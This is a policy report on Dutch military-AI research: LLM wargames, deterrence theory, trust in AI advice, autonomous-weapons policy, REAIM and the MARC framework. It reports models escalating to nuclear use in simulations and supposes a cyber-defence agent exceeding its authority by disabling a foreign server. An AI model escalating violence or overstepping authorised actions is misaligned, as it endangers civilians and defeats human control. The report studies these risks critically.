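Meerveld and co-authors consider it dangerous to put models "in the driving seat", and distinguish this from their own use of them. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Those models are now old, but newer ones still raise this concern. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated with three frontier models.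 Across 21 match-ups, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%.

The models played one another, so the percentages don't show whether people would have done better in the same game. They are still a reason not to involve a model that writes scenarios in the decisions. Keeping it out may become harder as models improve. Matlin and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are rapidly approaching expert level in strategic planning, and therefore call for more research into the models' safety.

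### Nuclear deterrence and algorithms

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Algorithmic Age* (2020), a chapter in the academy's yearbook, Lindelauf had already argued for formal methods as a remedy for human bias. Deterrence means threatening an opponent to prevent an attack. The chapter applies game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

Lindelauf introduces it with smugglers who can land two kilos of drugs at location A or one kilo at location B. The police can watch only one location at a time. If they divided their time equally, the smugglers would do best by always using B, though it seems natural to watch A more often.

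Let *p* be the probability that the police watch A. The smugglers expect to lose 2*p* kilos by landing at A and 1 − *p* by landing at B. The police do best when these are equal, which gives *p* = 1/3, so they should watch B two-thirds of the time. By the same calculation, the smugglers should use B two-thirds of the time. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own. The police then seize two-thirds of a kilo per shipment on average.

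The game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, is a common model of a nuclear crisis. The table lists country A's outcome first and ranks each side's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both hold back, either could gain by attacking, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Yet nuclear powers have held back for decades.

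A second model has the same problem. A challenger decides whether to move against a defender, who then resists or gives in. If war is the worst outcome for both, the defender will give in. The challenger foresees this and moves, so deterrence should fail.

Lindelauf answers that these models are too simple. Better ones let the two sides meet repeatedly, so that each can reward or punish the other's last move, or leave each side unsure of the other's aims. The second puzzle also disappears if the modeller gives the outcomes different values. But a model whose values can be changed until it fits past events is a poor guide to the next crisis.

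Lindelauf also says that game theory prescribes what a decision-maker *ought* to do, rather than describing what people do. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but deterrence depends on what the opponent will actually do. A leader who follows the best strategy against a rational enemy may be badly prepared for a frightened or misinformed one.

He expects algorithms to enter nuclear strategy in any case. They could use the Shapley value formula to rank targets by how much each adds to the value of striking a group of them. Game theory could help autonomous systems, such as Russia's nuclear-powered undersea drone, learn to behave around others. It could also help defend control systems against attackers who corrupt the data that algorithms learn from. He concludes that rational deterrence theory should remain integral to nuclear strategy.

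James Johnson (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, concludes the opposite, that existing theories of deterrence do not apply once AI is involved. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, studies Russia and points out that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently. She thinks AI makes these differences more dangerous by adding speed, opacity and biases of its own. The differences are also a problem for any algorithm that requires as input how much each side values each outcome.

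Contributors to the academy's own yearbook also had doubts. Lindelauf's chapter cites the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated traders contributed by making decisions in fractions of a second. Lindelauf also warns that nuclear and conventional forces share communication systems, so an attack on these systems could escalate a conventional war into a nuclear one. In *New Technologies and Deterrence*, in the same volume, Wilner and Casey (2020) expect AI to speed up crises and war.

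This is in some tension with the 2023 article, which treats deciding faster than the opponent as an advantage. Speed usually is an advantage for a brigade at a river crossing, but in a nuclear crisis a few extra minutes may allow someone to discover that a warning is false. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent how wargames can map AI nuclear dangers* also disputes the assumption that AI will reduce bias. It argues that human biases tend to favour aggression, and that AI may magnify them by leaving leaders less time or eroding their skills.

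### Trust and judgement

AI support can fail because people trust it too much or too little. Kahn and her co-authors cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Meerveld and colleagues have in mind cases like this, where civilians die because people ignore a machine's correct output.

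To measure both kinds of mistake, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

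In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched in 8.3% of trials with wrong advice and the public in 18.2%. They think military education may partly explain the difference but cannot prove it.

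They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, nearly the same as the public. This figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust. The 516 trials are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had. Many of the "rejections" therefore probably came from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Less reassuringly, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. A supplier or the ministry's own instructions could mislead an officer in the same way.

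Better software won't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of a planning tool that is right 97% of the time have little reason to check for mistakes.

Heavy use of such tools could also affect officers' own judgement. In virtue ethics, good judgement is a skill that people acquire by making decisions and answering for them. A lieutenant who mostly edits machine-written plans gets less of that practice, but may later be the commander who has to notice when a plan is wrong. Peter Olsthoorn, an ethicist at the academy, and Lambèr Royakkers of Eindhoven University of Technology have argued that commanders normally remain responsible for what military robots do. That responsibility is harder to carry for commanders who lack the experience to question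 a machine's output.

In a chapter published by TNO, Heijnen (2024) separates the moral decisions about making a system available, deploying it and using it. Heijnen's example is a base in a city that terrorists have attacked for months, mostly with cars. The case for a duty is most persuasive for making a system available, because a commander cannot choose to use a tool that is not available. A general duty to use AI does not settle whether to trust the tool's assessment of a particular car in a crowded street.

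## Influence on Dutch policy and the REAIM summits

In 2015 the Dutch government was unwilling to back a ban on autonomous weapons, but by 2022 it supported a ban on fully autonomous ones. Lawyers and ethicists at or connected to the academy wrote about these weapons throughout this period, but the studies of human control that ministers listed in 2022 came from elsewhere. The influence of academy researchers is clearer in the international debate on responsible military AI.

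A citation, a seat on a commission or a ministry-funded study shows some influence. Similar ideas in a paper and a policy are much weaker evidence, since the author and the officials may have read the same things.

### How the government came to support a ban

In 2015 the AIV and CAVV advised the government to insist on meaningful human control, but not to seek a moratorium. The government requested an update in June 2020, which was published at the end of 2021 and in English in April 2022. In it, the two bodies recommended an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, and both regulation of and investment in semi-autonomous ones. They changed their advice mainly because of how much states and armed groups had invested in such weapons since 2015.

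They argued that a fully autonomous weapon cannot itself apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, so using one is already illegal. A new protocol would state this explicitly and also prohibit developing such weapons. Roorda had rejected that kind of reasoning because, in his view, the law requires the attack to be lawful, not the weapon itself to be able to apply the law.

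Whether his objection succeeds depends on what "fully autonomous" covers. If it covers weapons like the Harpy, people have made some of the legal judgements beforehand. One passage suggests a narrower category of weapons that also teach themselves new rules. A ban on those would be easier to defend but would affect few existing weapons.

Another suggestion in the advice was strict state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. This would help with the hardest case in the accountability debate, where a drone kills civilians although nobody was careless.

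Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), then the foreign and defence ministers, accepted the recommendation of a ban in full. By their account, the Netherlands had long belonged to a group of countries that wanted existing law clarified but would not commit themselves to a ban. They attached several conditions:

- The definition must not cover the Goalkeeper or the Patriot air defence system, but must not be so narrow that the ban has no practical effect.
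- All states that are actively developing autonomous weapons should join.
- The Dutch armed forces must be able to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use.

The second condition makes the ban's success depend on the countries least interested in it. The third is reasonable, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether a country is researching an enemy's weapon or developing its own.

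The ministers were more cautious about the other proposals. They said that strict state responsibility was not part of existing law on this subject but promised to explore it. They rejected a duty to publish the legal reviews of new weapons in full, citing state security and commercial confidentiality.

Hoekstra and Ollongren also declined to define meaningful human control, because the amount required varies with the situation. A missile approaching over the open sea calls for different limits from a chaotic fight in a crowded city. The relevant factors include the type of target, how long the weapon operates and over how large an area. They cited the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swedish research institute SIPRI on the importance of context. Roorda had proposed similar limits in 2015, but the similarity alone does not show influence.

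The documented influence on Dutch policy comes from Ekelhof's work. The letter says that people can exercise control at several stages of a weapon's life, which is close to her account of control spread over many people. It then lists her doctoral thesis among the studies of human control that the government had funded. She wrote the thesis at VU Amsterdam, and none of the listed studies is from the academy.

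### What campaigners want, and what states agreed

By the middle of a UN conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign wants a wider prohibition than the Dutch ministers do. It objects to weapons that use sensor data to pick out people, because they reduce a person to an object for processing, which it calls digital dehumanisation. On this view, a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would still wrong the people it killed, because nobody had considered whether each of them should die.

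Advocates of a moratorium also argue that a pause is easier to accept before armed forces depend on a weapon. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, asked states to halt the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on a framework.

The Dutch ministers require human judgement in the decision to deploy a weapon. Their position might therefore allow a commander to let a drone hunt enemy soldiers in one valley for an hour, which the campaign would forbid because the targets are people. Better data on error rates would not settle that disagreement. The ministers' concern about the Goalkeeper does little to answer the campaign, since a rule against targeting people would not affect a gun that shoots down missiles.

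The ministers' better argument was that a treaty would probably not work unless the major military powers signed it. They therefore preferred to negotiate under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes those powers. Some states and campaigners wanted to move to a forum without a consensus rule, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

In September 2026, talks under a Dutch chair produced a text that all 128 participating states accepted. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) describes it as a possible basis for global rules. The convention's review conference had to decide in November what to do next. Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026) reports that the 128 countries agreed to work on international rules for two years.

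Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk" because armed forces are already using the technology. The Netherlands has kept the major powers in the talks, but any one of them can still block a treaty.

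Dutch defence plans make the delay more important. The June 2026 defence paper sets a goal for unmanned systems to produce more than half of the armed forces' operational effects within five years, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal*. Nieuws.nl's *Onbemande systemen worden de norm bij de Nederlandse krijgsmacht* (2026) also reports that these systems will become standard. A human can operate an unmanned vehicle throughout, but finding enough operators and protecting every radio link becomes harder as the number of vehicles grows.

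In September 2026 parliament's defence committee asked how the cabinet deals with the risks when it develops, buys and deploys unmanned systems. Ministers replied in a letter in October (1848.nl, *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Beckerman proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman over onderzoek* (2026) that an ethics committee review research done with or for Defence. Such a review could cover some of the academy's partnerships with civilian universities.

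Academy researchers seem to have said little in public about a ban. Meerveld and Lindelauf come closest in their 2025 policy note, which does not mention a ban but says that in high-intensity combat, ethical and legal standards require "full human control over weapon systems". Read literally, this is stricter than government policy and hard to reconcile with the Goalkeeper. It is also odd given the note's main point that requirements depend on context.

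### The ELSA Lab Defence

The academy also works on these questions as a partner in the ELSA Lab Defence. TNO leads the lab, and the other partners include Delft University of Technology, Leiden University, The Hague University of Applied Sciences, HCSS, the Ministry of Defence and the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague.

The lab aims to develop a method for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI in a particular context. It builds on value-sensitive design, in which engineers turn values such as privacy into technical requirements, and on research into explainable algorithms and human-machine teams. The method is a way of asking questions about a system rather than a set of rules for the armed forces.

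The academy's partnership is documented, but its contribution to the results is hard to separate from that of the other partners. Influence on policy is plausible because the ministry belongs to the consortium and could adopt the method directly. The ministry's membership also makes the lab less independent of the ministry, its most likely user.

### Three summits and a commission

The Dutch government has put more diplomatic effort into military AI as a whole. In February 2023 it held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and two more followed. Each summit produced a non-binding document.

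| Summit | Document | States endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | 58 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 |

The first two totals come from GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025). The third is the number of countries, including the Netherlands, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed when the summit ended, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

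This was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS considers a fourth summit uncertain.

Support for the REAIM texts fell as they became more practical. *Pathways to Action* (2026) calls for steps to put the earlier principles into practice. Dawn counts 20 principles in it, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. It also calls on states to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", which leaves them free to share very little. Relations between the major powers may have contributed more to the fall in support than the more demanding text did.

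The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first summit and asked HCSS to run its secretariat. Byung-se Yun of South Korea chaired the commission. The 17 other commissioners included Michael Horowitz, whose minimum version of human control the AIV and CAVV had borrowed in 2015. Lindelauf was one of 31 expert advisers.

The commission published its report in September 2025. The report's central idea is "responsibility by design", meaning that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start, and into the organisations that use it. Its three guiding principles are compliance with international law, a structured process of design and testing that leaves people responsible for critical decisions, and enough training and institutional support for them to make those decisions well.

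GC REAIM also makes five core recommendations:

1. Translate law and ethical principles into detailed guidance, including on which uses of AI are unlawful.
2. Agree, in legally binding form, that humans decide whether to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility from a system's conception to its retirement.
4. Set up a permanent international dialogue, which could start from a yearly REAIM meeting.
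5. Create a network of experts to help states that have less knowledge of the subject.

The second is the most specific, because an observer could tell whether a state had signed such a commitment. The fourth already looks doubtful if there may be no further summit. Commissioners and experts took part in the 2026 meeting, and HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* credits them with helping to shape its outcomes, though HCSS serves the commission whose work it was describing.

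Lindelauf's influence on the report is documented but limited. GC REAIM cites his note with Meerveld in its introductory description of military operations, beside a sentence on how requirements differ between land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. According to the report, the experts' notes informed parts of it, but the commissioners alone are responsible for its views. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft, had more power over the text as a commissioner and member of the drafting committee.

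### Seventy-five contexts

That note summarises the academy's most concrete proposal, the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework. Meerveld, Lonneke Peperkamp, Marie Šafář Postma and Lindelauf presented it in full in *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025). They wanted to close the gap between broad principles, such as NATO's, and the practical guidance that developers and soldiers need.

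The framework classifies a use of AI in three ways:

- **Domain:** land, sea, air, space or cyberspace.
- **Type of operation:** offensive kinetic, offensive non-kinetic, defensive kinetic, defensive non-kinetic, or service and support. "Kinetic" means using physical force.
- **Phase of conflict:** peace, the grey zone of hostile acts short of open war, or high-intensity warfare.

Five domains, five types and three phases give 75 contexts. The distinctions might matter for transparency, for example. An underwater drone looking for mines works with noisy sonar data and may have to act within seconds, so its operator needs to see its confidence level. A satellite avoiding debris follows fairly predictable orbits, and its operators often have hours or days to check the calculation.

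A cyber agent is a harder case. Suppose one protects a regional electricity grid. The country is at peace, but a hostile state has been probing its infrastructure for months. The agent detects a substation's control computer sending data to an unknown server abroad. This scenario falls under cyberspace, defensive non-kinetic operations and the grey zone.

Meerveld and Lindelauf say that proportionality matters most in that context. The response must stop the intruder without disrupting civilian services, raising tensions or violating another state's sovereignty. This requirement is broader than the proportionality rule in international humanitarian law, which concerns civilian harm in an attack. The agent might therefore isolate the computer but leave the foreign server alone.

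Because nobody can approve each step at that speed, people have to control the agent beforehand, by testing it and limiting what it may do, and afterwards, by tracing its actions. Roorda proposes much the same solution for weapons. The armed forces should also work openly with civilian agencies.

If the agent went on to disable the foreign server, the case might move from a defensive context to an offensive one. The framework would help by prompting the staff to notice the change and ask who had authorised it. But it contains no guidance on whether the agent may cut power to a hospital for ten minutes to save the rest of the grid, or who should decide.

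The scheme mostly sorts cases. Meerveld and Lindelauf call it "non-deterministic" and accept that real operations often cross its boundaries. When that happens, users can combine several contexts.

A more serious problem is that the three dimensions leave out time, area and the presence of civilians. A drone that spends twenty minutes over an empty quarry and one that searches inhabited farmland for six hours both count as air, offensive kinetic and high-intensity warfare. The Dutch government had already named time and area as criteria for human control in 2022, and had used a densely populated area as its example of a place that needs different limits.

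The policy note proposes two ways to make the contexts more specific. The first is a database of military AI incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity. Armed forces would classify each failure by its context and severity, from a minor sensor error to an autonomous weapon that fires wrongly, and use the records in risk assessments and training. Reporting would be mandatory, on the model of the EU's AI Act, although the Act exempts military systems.

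Rules would be better grounded in actual failures than in imagined ones. But armed forces have good reasons to keep such failures secret, since an enemy could exploit them, and the note does not explain how to overcome this. If each country kept its own database secret, each database would contain few serious incidents.

The second proposal is structured ethical dialogue using guidance ethics, a method developed by Peter-Paul Verbeek and Daniël Tijink. Participants first analyse a case in its context. Operators, planners, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers then discuss which values are at stake and work out possible courses of action. The results go into an online repository, where later groups can revise them.

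The rules would have to come from these dialogues. At one dialogue a month, covering all 75 contexts once would take more than six years. The list of participants also leaves out civilians who live where the armed forces would use the system, although these civilians might disagree with the planners about which risks are acceptable.

A fair test of the method would be to give the same case to two groups that had not met. If both set similar limits for the agent on the electricity grid, a commander could use those limits as a rule. If they didn't, the armed forces would still have to decide which group's answer to follow.
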